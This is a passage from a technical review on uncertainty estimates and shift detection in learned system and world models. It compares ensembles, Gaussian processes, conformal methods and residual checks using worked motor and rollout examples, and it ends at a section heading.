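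Training can also reduce diversity. Mouli and colleagues contrast their method, which rewards diversity, with AtmoRep, a weather model whose training makes its outputs more alike.

An uncertainty estimate built around one trained network can fail similarly. Mouli and colleagues trained a network on the Stefan equation with one parameter between 0.6 and 0.7. A Bayesian method applied after training gave a reasonable band around the solution in that range. When the parameter was between 0.5 and 0.55, the predictions oscillated and the bounds were no longer reasonable.

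There is also evidence that diversity among ensemble members adds little. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles of image classifiers on familiar and shifted photographs. The members disagreed more on the shifted photographs. But among photographs on which individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds. A single classifier's probabilities therefore already contained most of the warning. This result doesn't carry over directly to a system model that predicts only one value for each output. Such a model has no class probabilities, so disagreement may be the only warning available.

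### Learned features that merge different inputs

Feature collapse can also keep a Gaussian process's uncertainty low, because a new input with the same features as an old one gets the same prediction and variance.

Suppose a room has two radiators that always had the same setting in the recordings. A network could learn their average setting as a single feature. A new plan turns one radiator fully on and the other off, so the average is 0.5, which is common in the recordings. If the thermometer hangs beside the hot radiator, the predicted temperature will be much too low.

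Averaging the two radiator settings discards information before the Gaussian process computes any distance. Suppose there is one noise-free recording, with both radiators at 0.5, and the kernel is exp(−8d²), where d is the distance between two inputs. If the inputs are the raw settings, the new plan, with one radiator at 1 and the other at 0, is at d² = 0.5, and its standard deviation is more than 99.9% of the value before any data. If the inputs are averages, the plan has the same input as the recording, so d = 0 and the standard deviation is zero.

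Tangsali and colleagues warn that their Gaussian process has no distance signal in such a case. Their total variance does not solve the problem, because the network that estimates the remaining error uses the same features. The result also depends on how the engineer scales the features and how well the representative points that summarize the data cover them.

A variance computed over all the weights can retain information that the last layer lacks. In the linear model y = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two settings, the recordings determine only the sum of a₁ and a₂. The difference between a₁ and a₂ keeps its prior variance, so the new plan's uncertainty is high unless the prior was very narrow. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain loses this advantage, because that layer receives only the average of the two settings.

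### Twelve methods under graded shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares many methods on seven public engineering data sets as inputs move away from the training data. The models predict single numbers rather than output sequences, but the shifts resemble those that engineers face.

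| Data set | Predicted quantity | Training data | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older concrete |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Lower relative speeds | Higher relative speeds |
| Naval | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
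| Turbofan | Remaining engine life | One type of fault | A second type added |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

They tested each model at three degrees of shift. With no shift, the test cases were a random sample from the same conditions as the training data. With soft shift, they leaned towards one end, such as hotter hours, but still overlapped with the training data. The table shows the hard shift, which for the first five data sets is an input shift beyond the trained range. For the last two it is mainly a system change, because the inputs overlap but the rule linking them to the output differs.

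Lawal and colleagues trained every method five times on each data set and tuned it without shifted data. The target coverage was 95% of true outputs. The table gives average coverage over the seven data sets, and the average interval width under hard shift as a multiple of the output's range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
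| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformal boosted-tree quantiles | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 0.27 |
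| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 88%, where it answers | 0.36 |

The first eleven methods always return an interval, and their average coverage under hard shift was between 40 and 75%. A statistical test showed no systematic difference in their rankings, although seven data sets are too few to rule one out. Average coverage was 46% on the five data sets that required extrapolation and 81% on the other two.

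Average coverage also hid failures under soft shift. The ensemble covered 91% of outputs overall, but only 81% in its worst subgroup. In three of the data sets, the subgroups were ranges of the shifted variable, so the worst one was the furthest from the training data.

Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over the 77 combinations of method and data set. But the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift still covered only 40 to 55% of outputs, because their intervals did not widen enough.

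### Why the intervals failed

A decision tree divides the training range at cut-off values and predicts a constant in each part. Beyond the last cut-off, the prediction and the interval no longer change. In the Energy data, heating load rises with glazing. In one run that Lawal and colleagues examined, two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. The intervals from the tree-based methods, including the conformal ones, contained only 2 to 4% of outputs on this data set and none on the yacht data. Conformal calibration had adjusted the intervals using errors from the trained range, where the trees were accurate.

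The Gaussian process gave wider intervals, but the width depended on the kernel. With the default kernel, its intervals covered every output in the naval data because they were twice as wide as the output's range. Tuning replaced this kernel with one that fitted the training data better, and coverage fell to 80%. On the Energy data, however, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

The standard deviation depends heavily on the choice of kernel. In the earlier Gaussian process with one recording at −10 °C, the kernel exp(−d²/50) gave a standard deviation of 0.99 °C at −20 °C. With exp(−d²/800), which treats temperatures four times as far apart as equally similar, it is 0.47 °C. Recordings from mild nights may fit both kernels equally well.

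Tuning improved results only when the test data were similar to the training data. Lawal and colleagues scored intervals by their width plus a large penalty for each output that fell outside them. The rank correlation between improvement on held-out training data and improvement on the test data was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned version beat the default in 49% of cases.

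Weighted conformal prediction failed less often because it often declined to answer. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. If too few of them do, no finite interval has the required weight behind it, and the method returns an infinite one. The effective number of calibration cases is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each case. Ten cases with equal weight count as ten, but if one has a weight of 10 and the other nine have a weight of 1, they count as only 3.3.

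On the five extrapolation data sets, the method abstained on 98% of shifted cases, so abstention can flag a shift without true outputs. It rarely abstained on familiar cases, except on the very small yacht data set, where it abstained on 31% of them. However, a range check would also have flagged every extrapolated case, since each lay beyond the trained range of a known input. Abstaining also didn't make the remaining answers safe. On the concrete data set, the method answered only 3% of shifted cases, and its intervals covered 67% of those. It answered 63% of cases with the new engine fault and its intervals covered 97% of those, but this coverage wasn't guaranteed, because reweighting the inputs can't correct for a change in the system.

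Calibration data can also make intervals too narrow without any shift. When Lawal and colleagues let measurements from one engine appear in both the training and the calibration data, the constant-width conformal method's coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% for engines in the worst band of remaining life. An engine the model has seen is easier to predict than a new one, so the calibration errors were too small. For the same reason, an engineer who sets a flag's threshold should hold out whole engines, buildings or robots if the model will run on new ones.

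### A useful ranking behind a poor interval

The ensemble's intervals contained only 60% of outputs under hard shift, but they were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation between width and error of 0.65 across the data sets. For the tree-based quantile methods, the median correlation was between 0.22 and 0.23. Intervals of constant width can't indicate which errors are larger.

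A flag can work even if the uncertainty grows more slowly than the error, as long as it rises above its familiar range. An interval also needs the uncertainty to match the size of the error. Suppose that on familiar nights, the heated room's model has errors of about 0.1 °C and a standard deviation of about 0.1 °C that never exceeds 0.15 °C. On a −20 °C night, the standard deviation is 0.3 °C and the error is 1.5 °C. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction extends only 0.6 °C, so it misses the true temperature. A flag with its threshold at 0.15 °C still catches the night, because the standard deviation is twice the threshold.

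A single scaling factor can't correct the standard deviations on both cold and familiar nights. Multiplying them all by five would match them to the error on the cold night, but would make the intervals on familiar nights five times too wide. The engineer would need true outputs from cold nights to find a separate factor for those nights. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the training conditions would recover any of the lost coverage.

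The median correlation of 0.65 is encouraging, but it doesn't measure detection, because it compares shifted cases only with each other. A flag has to separate them from familiar cases. If every shifted case had a lower uncertainty than every familiar one, the correlation could still be high, but the flag would never go off. The mean correlation over the data sets was lower than the median, at 0.52, so the ranking was poor on at least some of them.

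Uncertainty that does not grow with the error can still flag unfamiliar inputs if it stays above the threshold. In the example with two uncertain weights, it levels off at 0.077, well above its value of 0.014 on familiar inputs. A threshold of 0.02 therefore flags u = 2, u = 4 and u = 10, but can't show which is worst. With one uncertain weight, the same threshold flags none of them. If the uncertainty rises and then falls, as in the carbon models, it may reveal moderate extrapolation but miss extreme cases. A range check catches those extreme cases and adds very little work, so it is worth using alongside the uncertainty score.

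An engineer can check for these failures before using the flag by holding back recordings from one extreme of the conditions. With data down to −10 °C, they can train the model on nights above 0 °C and test it on the colder ones, whose true temperatures are known. If the errors grow on those nights but the uncertainty does not, the flag isn't fit for colder nights. If both grow, the flag has passed a test at up to ten degrees beyond the training data. The carbon models are a reason not to assume that it also works thirty degrees beyond.

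## When the system changes but the inputs look familiar

In the failures described so far, uncertainty rose too little when the input was unfamiliar. But a system can also change while its inputs stay the same. A detector that doesn't use true outputs cannot detect such a change, even if its uncertainty follows the errors well on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the score stays the same

An output-free score is a function S(D, u\*) of the training data D and the new input u\*. Suppose system A produced the data, and system B is the same system after a fault. Given u\*, A returns y_A and B returns y_B. The score uses neither output, so it is the same for both systems, however much y_A and y_B differ. If the detector uses random numbers, as dropout does, the probability of a flag is the same for both systems.

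If a fault doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, a threshold that flags 5% of healthy runs also flags 5% of faulty ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance and ensemble disagreement performed close to this level in Mittag and colleagues' pendulum test.

Suppose a motor's speed is y = g·u, where u is the commanded voltage. An engineer records 100 speeds at 10 V with a noise standard deviation of 1 rad/s, and the fit gives g = 10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. For a command of 8 V, the model predicts 80 rad/s with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.08, so the surprise index is 0.1%. Then a fault in the amplifier halves the voltage that reaches the motor. At a command of 8 V, the motor now turns at 40 rad/s. The error is 500 times the epistemic standard deviation, but the index is still 0.1%. With 400 recordings of the healthy motor instead of 100, the index would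 be 0.05% and the error would still be 40 rad/s. A single speed measurement would reveal the fault.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who knows the training distribution and the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if their assumptions about the shift are strong enough to fix the rule linking inputs to labels. An input shift within the training range meets this condition, because the rule stays the same by definition. But no one can tell from the inputs alone whether a shift is of this kind.

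*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. It constructs two possible futures with identical inputs but different labels. More unlabelled inputs can't distinguish them, so a method that must be reliable in both has to return larger sets than one of them requires. For the motor, an interval that contains the speed at 8 V with or without the fault must stretch from 40 to 80 rad/s, which is too wide to be useful. Enough labelled examples from the new conditions solve the problem. With ten classes, 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence overall, the paper's method has infinite thresholds until it has 57 examples per class.

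A system change can be detected without labels when it also alters the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts these mixed changes as detectable, along with pure input shifts. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors rely on system changes and input shifts often happening together.

### When earlier outputs leave a trace

Many system models also receive recent measured outputs, so the score becomes S(D, u\*, y_past). The proof then applies only if the past outputs are the same too. Once the changed system has produced a measurement, the score can respond to it if the model's prediction or uncertainty depends on it in a useful way.

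Suppose the motor takes time to change speed:

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k) + 5·u(k)

Suppose a motor's speed at the next step is 0.5 times its current speed plus 5 times the voltage, so that it turns at 80 rad/s under a steady 8 V. If a fault reduces the voltage coefficient from 5 to 2.5, the speed drops to 60 rad/s, then 50, and eventually settles at 40. The model still uses the old coefficient, so it keeps predicting 60 rad/s for the next step when the measured speed is 40 rad/s and the command is 8 V.

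Whether an input of 40 rad/s at 8 V looks unfamiliar depends on the recordings. If the voltage always changed slowly, the recorded speed was always close to ten times the voltage, so this combination is new and raises the uncertainty. If the voltage sometimes jumped from 4 to 8 V, the healthy motor also passed through 40 rad/s at 8 V, so the uncertainty stays low.

In the second case, the fault shows in how the speed changes over time. With 8 V applied, a healthy motor at 40 rad/s speeds up to 60 rad/s, while the faulty one stays at 40 rad/s. A model that also receives the previous speed and voltage has this evidence in its input. But in recordings from a healthy motor, the previous speed adds no information beyond the current speed, so training does not reward the network for using it.

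### A block on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement responds to such evidence in a world model. They used DINO-WM, which converts each camera image into a list of features with a fixed network and trains a smaller network to predict the next features. In the simulated task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a floor. The predictor receives the last three images, the pusher's position and velocity, and the planned action. It gets information about the block only from the images.

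Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and measured how much their predictions differed. To express errors in physical units, they trained a separate network, called a probe, to read the block's position from the features. They ran 200 pairs of simulations for each condition. Both runs in a pair had the same start and actions, but something changed partway through one of them. The predictors predicted one step ahead from real images, so the change could affect their input. The table gives the average ratio of the changed run to the unchanged one.

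| Change | Physical error | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged runs flagged only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. For the shove, the ratio was exactly 1.00, as the proof implies, because the shove was not yet in the input. Two steps later, the displaced block was in all the relevant images, yet disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level, more than any physical change did. A fourth physical change, a sluggish arm, did not affect any of the three measures.

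Disagreement normally increased with how far the block moved (rank correlation 0.57). The block moved nearly twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have gone up. But when Khan and Šiljak grouped steps with similar movement, disagreement was 14 to 45% lower on the slippery floor in all five groups.

### Removing the motion from the past frames

The fixed features contained evidence of the slippery floor. A small classifier given the same three images distinguished slippery runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, although Khan and Šiljak caution that it may have used differences in the block's path rather than in how it slid. The probe could also locate the block to within about 3 pixels, much less than the 46 pixels the sliding block typically moved over the three images.

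To test whether the predictors used this motion, Khan and Šiljak altered the two earlier images and left the current image and action unchanged. In one version, they replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that nothing appeared to move. In another, they replaced them with images from a different run.

Removing the motion hardly mattered. On the slippery floor, prediction error rose by 2 to 3% for the three predictors and fell by 2.5% for the fully trained model that DINO-WM's developers released. Disagreement rose by 5%. Replacing the earlier images with images from a different run raised the error by 6 to 65% and disagreement by 24 to 28%. The predictors therefore used the earlier images, but not the block's movement between them, which they needed to predict the slide.

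This happens because a predictor could fit the training data very well without using the block's motion or representing friction. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the action nearly determine what happens next. The data also contained only one level of friction.

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not solve this. Different starting weights or image encoders change how the members extrapolate from the information they use. If none of them uses the block's motion, abnormal motion doesn't change their predictions, so the disagreement between them doesn't increase.

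This argument is convincing for ordinary ensembles, but some kinds of more diverse ensemble might help, and Khan and Šiljak did not test one. Suppose a model predicts a block's next movement as a·p + b·v, where p is the push and v is the block's last movement, and that p and v were always equal in training. Only the sum a + b affects the fit, so a member with a = 1 and b = 0 fits as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1. If the block has just slid 10 pixels without a push, the first predicts no further movement and the second predicts another 10 pixels. An ensemble would need both kinds of member to show this disagreement, and ordinary training may produce only the first.

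The study covers one task and one world model, in a simulator without randomness. Its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, so the exact flag rates could change with longer training. The ratios are less sensitive to this because they compare each predictor with itself. The probe is also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels compared with 7.9 for the predictors, but correcting for its error raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. Cao and Bansal's experiment with a simulated car on a slippery patch supports the same conclusion.

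### Disagreement as a guide to difficulty

The same disagreement tracked prediction error when the system had not changed. One step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it separated the worst quarter of predictions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80. Part of this relationship came from the block's movement, but the correlation was still 0.41 among steps with equal movement.

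In a rollout, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Starting from three real images instead of one made no difference. Both error and disagreement grow as a rollout gets longer, so a test that pools all steps makes disagreement look more useful than it is. In such a test, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. That growth doesn't help a planner compare imagined rollouts of equal length. Because a rollout receives no new images, a floor that becomes slippery partway through cannot affect its disagreement.

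### Training on many systems

Varying the system during training can hide the problem if it is the only remedy. Suppose half of the motor recordings come from healthy motors and half from motors with the amplifier fault, all unlabelled. At 8 V the speeds are 80 and 40 rad/s, and the model that minimizes squared error predicts 60, which is wrong for both. A model that also learns the noise gives a standard deviation of about 20 rad/s, but treats it as aleatoric. With many recordings, the epistemic part shrinks towards zero. An interval based on the full predictive variance would cover both motors, but the surprise index would stay low.

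Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, measured the effect on planning in Push-T. They took a world model trained under one set of physical conditions and trained it further on many simulated worlds that differed in friction, damping, motor strength and other properties. Their own version adds a memory of what happened after each action in the current world. A network summarizes this memory in a short code, which the predictor receives as an extra input. The table shows how often the planner reached its goal.

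| Model | Properties inside the training range | Outside the range | New kinds of change | Several changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in one world | 64.9% | 54.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Many worlds, no memory | 56.3% | 50.3% | 66.5% | 32.0% |
| Many worlds, empty memory | 63.6% | 56.4% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| Many worlds, memory from another world | 58.1% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Many worlds, memory from this world | 86.3% | 72.3% | 84.5% | 53.2% |

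Training a model without a memory on many worlds made planning worse in every group. The gain came from combining varied training with evidence about the current world.

A model without memory can sometimes predict well because the current state already contains evidence of the system's hidden properties. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent on a grid with a hidden wind. Knowing the wind would improve the prediction of the next step by an average of 0.87 nats, a unit of information, if every position in the grid's interior counted equally. At the positions the agent actually visited, the improvement was only 0.08 nats, mostly because the wind had already pushed the agent to one side. When they moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the improvement rose to 0.72 nats. Good predictions across varied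 systems therefore don't prove that a model has inferred the hidden property, and the model may fail when a run starts from a state that gives no hint of that property.

### Inferring the system from recent history

A model with a suitable memory infers the hidden property and uses it as another input. In the motor example, a measured speed of 40 rad/s after a long period at 8 V implies a gain of 5, so the model should predict 30 rad/s at 6 V. An output-free detector could then react to the system change. If training covered gains from 5 to 10 and the inferred gain is 2, even a range check would flag it.

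The evidence that history improves predictions is strong. In Pinon and colleagues' experiments, one earlier episode reduced the typical error in predicting where a pushed block would end up from 31 to 12 pixels, and 150 episodes reduced it to 10. Their best model also used the true physical properties of the training worlds to guide training. Without this guidance, the success rate outside the training range was 65.7%, still well above the 50.3% without a memory. On recordings from a real robot, however, the memory reduced prediction error by only 1.3%.

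*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) reports that a visual world model's accuracy on new combinations of familiar mechanisms rose from 31.6% to 69.3% when it received 256 earlier transitions, with no change to its weights. Even with this history, in one world the model often predicted movement through a gate that should have blocked it.

Giving a model more past images may not be enough. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhysiCalWorld*, trained DINO-WM on 135 versions of Push-T in which the block's centre of mass varied. The planner succeeded in 53.3% of 75 tasks with the usual short history, 54.7% with a long one, and 62.7% when a separate network first condensed a clip of exploratory pushes into a single descriptor. The descriptor therefore added only seven successes over the short history. In a task where a robot slid a puck of unknown mass and friction, the descriptor raised success from 26.7%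 to 56.0%, while a long history lowered it to 24.0%.

The clip must include contact or motion, because an untouched block gives no evidence about its mass. Jin and Chou (2026), in *IMPULSE*, therefore had a simulated pusher give each block three test pushes. The blocks looked alike but differed in friction, bounciness and resistance to turning. The pushes reduced the error of a forecast one second ahead by 11.6 to 12.8% on 512 new blocks. An engineer can do the same with a motor by applying a short, harmless test voltage before a demanding run, although the warning then requires a new measurement.

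History becomes misleading when the system changes again. In the table, a memory from another world was worse than an empty one for properties inside the training range and for combined changes. It helped in the other cases because some of the other worlds differed from the original in a similar way. When Pinon and colleagues switched worlds every 25 episodes, adapting with a memory limited to the last 50 transitions took about ten episodes.

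*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed for sudden changes. It uses the difference between each prediction and the next measured state to update two corrections. The fast correction shrinks by 20% at every step, so the effect of a brief bump soon disappears. The slow one persists, so the model still accounts for a heavy load when it predicts 40 steps ahead without measurements. Over 1,586 simulated changes, the model's error fell by 59% within four steps, compared with 49% for the best rival methods. On real flights of a drone with engine or control-surface faults, its error was at least 13% lower than every rival's.

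These experiments tested prediction and planning, but not whether the model's uncertainty can signal that the system has changed. Khan and Šiljak name that as the next test to run. Some methods already compute an uncertainty that could be used as this signal. For example, the model in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) infers a mean and a variance for a robot's hidden properties, but uses only the mean when it predicts.

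Rufolo and colleagues carry the uncertainty through to the predicted output. They trained their model on many simulated hysteretic systems, then fitted it to a new one using between 100 and 5,000 measured samples. With more samples, the estimated uncertainty fell steadily and coverage stayed close to its target. The new system's properties lay within the training range, and the system did not change during the recording. If it had, the model would have been fitted to samples from before and after the change as if they came from one system, and the extra samples would still have narrowed the uncertainty.

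### Checking the residual

A residual check has the most direct evidence because it doesn't rely on the model having learned to use its history. For the 80-pixel shove, Khan and Šiljak found that the residual flagged 85% of runs and disagreement flagged 6%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. In two robot-arm examples from Zhang and colleagues, the residual rose to 4.3 and 31.8 times its previous value when the arm picked up a load as its joint friction changed.

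The residual can also help a model that infers the system from its history. A sudden run of large residuals suggests that the system has changed and the stored measurements no longer describe it, so the engineer can discard them and start again. Neither the residual nor the history can reveal a change until the first measurement after it. If a motor loses half its gain overnight, its first command in the morning will produce the wrong speed unless someone tests the motor beforehand.

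## When the model predicts many steps from its own predictions

A rollout carries its errors from one step to the next, with no measurement to correct them. A detector that scores each step separately measures how uncertain the model is about the next step from the current predicted state, but not how far that state already is from the real one.

### A start that fades from the prediction

Take the model

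x(k+1) = 0.9 · x(k) + u(k)

The gap between two rollouts with the same inputs but different starting values shrinks by 10% at every step, so after 50 steps it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its initial size. This rate depends on the model's coefficient of 0.9, not on the real system.

Suppose x stays between −1 and 1 in every recording, where the correct coefficient is 0.9, and the fitted coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.02. Above 1, x shrinks by only 1% per step in the real system. A rollout starts at x = 10, with u = 0 for simplicity. The table gives two versions of the epistemic standard deviation. One covers a single step and equals 0.02 times the previous state. The other uses Forgione and Piga's sensitivity recursion, which carries the effect of one coefficient error through the whole sequence.

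| | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | 9.00 | 3.49 | 0.05 |
| Real state | 9.90 | 9.04 | 6.05 |
| Error | 0.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Uncertainty of the single step | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Uncertainty carried through the rollout | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

In normal operation, the single-step uncertainty reaches at most 0.02. A threshold at that value flags steps 1 to 22. From step 23, the predicted states that the model uses as inputs are inside the recorded range and the flags stop, although the real state is still 7.9.

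The carried uncertainty can reach 0.2 in normal operation. With a threshold at that level, the flag stays up until step 34, then drops too, because the recursion multiplies the earlier sensitivity by the model's own coefficient, 0.9, at every step. Rolling out each ensemble member separately would not avoid this, because members with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.92 end at 0.02 and 0.15, close to each other but far from 6.05.

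Scoring a rollout by the highest uncertainty at any step, as suggested earlier for setting thresholds, catches the unfamiliar start in the example, but it can't detect an error that builds up while every step looks familiar.

The starting state's influence on the predictions should fade if it also fades in the real system. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested simulated linear systems and robots, and found that the system's dynamics affected the growth of errors more than anything else they varied. The error soon levelled off in simple stable systems, but grew quickly as the systems were made closer to unstable.

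### One lasting error or a new one at each step

Even a method that adds up uncertainty over a rollout can get the total wrong if it treats the model's error as a fresh draw at every step. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate this with

x(k+1) = 0.95 · x(k) + θ + w(k)

where w is noise and θ is an unknown offset with standard deviation σ. If θ is constant, its effect builds up to θ/(1 − 0.95), or 20θ, so its contribution to the spread is 20σ. If the calculation draws a new θ at each step, the draws partly cancel and their contribution settles at σ/√(1 − 0.95²), or 3.2σ. The second calculation understates the lasting error by a factor of six, even though both give the same uncertainty for a single step.

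Picking a new ensemble member at each step of a rollout is the same mistake. *SJEPA* (2026) recommends drawing one member and keeping it for the whole rollout, but drawing new noise at each step. It also advises checking coverage separately for each prediction length, because a model with good one-step intervals can have poor ones many steps ahead.

Keeping the error consistent takes more computation. Hewing and colleagues describe an exact way to sample whole trajectories for a Gaussian process, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. With their faster approximation, it grows with the square. The approximation was almost perfect for the constant offset but had significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, warns that sampling also becomes impractical over long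 horizons.

None of these methods accounts for the model's bias. When Frauenknecht and colleagues use their running total to stop rollouts, they also assume that bias is negligible wherever they let the model run. In the example that starts at 10, this assumption fails at the first step.

### Falling disagreement and growing error

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement tracks accumulated error in the recurrent world models that Dreamer, a popular reinforcement learning method, uses. These models predict the reward and the next latent state, and Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts.

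The experiments used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps each, all repeated with a second version of the latent state. An ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state. At every step, all five received the same predicted state and action, so their disagreement was a score for that single step.

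From rollouts of each trained model, Berger and colleagues selected the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each start. They decoded the body's position from each latent state and compared it with the true position in the simulator under the same actions. They call the average distance between the decoded and true positions the proprioceptive discrepancy.

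| Rollout | Start | Disagreement | Physical discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Familiar | Low and stable | Grew |
| Imagined | Unfamiliar | High at first, soon down to familiar levels | Grew |
| New image at every step | Familiar | – | Stayed low |
| New image at every step | Unfamiliar | – | High at first, then fell |

Using 5,000 rollouts per setting, Berger and colleagues also found that the imagined rollouts systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. The reward predictions were accurate when the model received a new image at every step.

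Some of the fall in disagreement may come from the choice of starting states. States picked for extreme disagreement will tend to lead to less extreme ones, even in a sound model. But selection can't explain the result for familiar starts, where the error grew while disagreement stayed low throughout. That result is also more worrying for detection, because distrusting a whole rollout after a single flag doesn't help if no step is ever flagged.

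### The attractor account

Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an attractor, a region that rollouts approach from many different starts. In the model with coefficient 0.9 and no input, the attractor is x = 0. In their account, the recurrent model's transitions lead towards latent states that are common in the training data, even when the real body is doing something else. The ensemble members agree in those states because they have plenty of data there. As the policy improves, much of that data comes from successful behaviour, which would also explain the excess reward.

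Berger and colleagues' evidence for the attractor itself is partly qualitative. They projected the latent states onto two dimensions, drew arrows for the average movement in each part of the plane, and overlaid example rollouts from the best training run for each task. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of arrows. They describe these patterns as observations rather than definitive findings, and a two-dimensional projection can hide differences in the other dimensions.

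For contrast, they plotted an ensemble that works on directly measured states, such as joint angles and speeds, for a similar cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, and both error and uncertainty were high, so a detector could have reacted to the uncertainty. The comparison uses example rollouts from one task, so it doesn't show that every model of measured states behaves this way. The stable model at the start of this section also works on a measured state, but its uncertainty falls.

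Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these recurrent models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't remove it. They have not tested that explanation. Their decoder also reconstructs body positions imperfectly, which adds some error to every measured discrepancy.

### Tests in other world models

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* examined disagreement among five separately trained predictors that share a fixed image encoder. The task was again a simulated cheetah, with predictions five steps ahead, and the error was in the predicted image features rather than in physical positions. As mentioned earlier, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 under the task policy and 0.027 under random actions (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080). A follow-up varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately, and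 disagreement ranked the errors less well in both cases.

The study then averaged disagreement with a support score, which measures how far the features lie from the training data. For these predictors, the average ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, raising the correlation by 0.024. The same formula made the ranking slightly worse on two other kinds of world model:

| World model | Disagreement | Disagreement and support | Support alone |
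|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, three runs | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel, three runs | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The evidence for an attractor was mixed. The predicted outcomes of different actions lay closer together than the real outcomes and moved towards the training data and away from the true trajectories. But the results did not meet the study's preset joint criterion for an attractor.

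Khan and Šiljak found no attractor in DINO-WM. Over 50 steps from familiar starts, disagreement rose roughly linearly but ranked the errors less and less well. Across the studies, disagreement is informative for short predictions near the training data and much less so elsewhere. Whether it falls, stays flat or rises during a rollout varies between studies and seems to depend on the model.

*LeHami* (2026) measured the contraction directly. On a simulated pendulum without energy loss, rollouts from different starting images should stay apart, but with two ordinary latent predictors, the distance between the rollouts shrank steadily relative to the true distance. A predictor built to preserve volume in its latent space kept the distance correct. Even without the contraction, its rollouts drifted from the truth beyond the eight steps used in training.

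### A search that selects the missed errors

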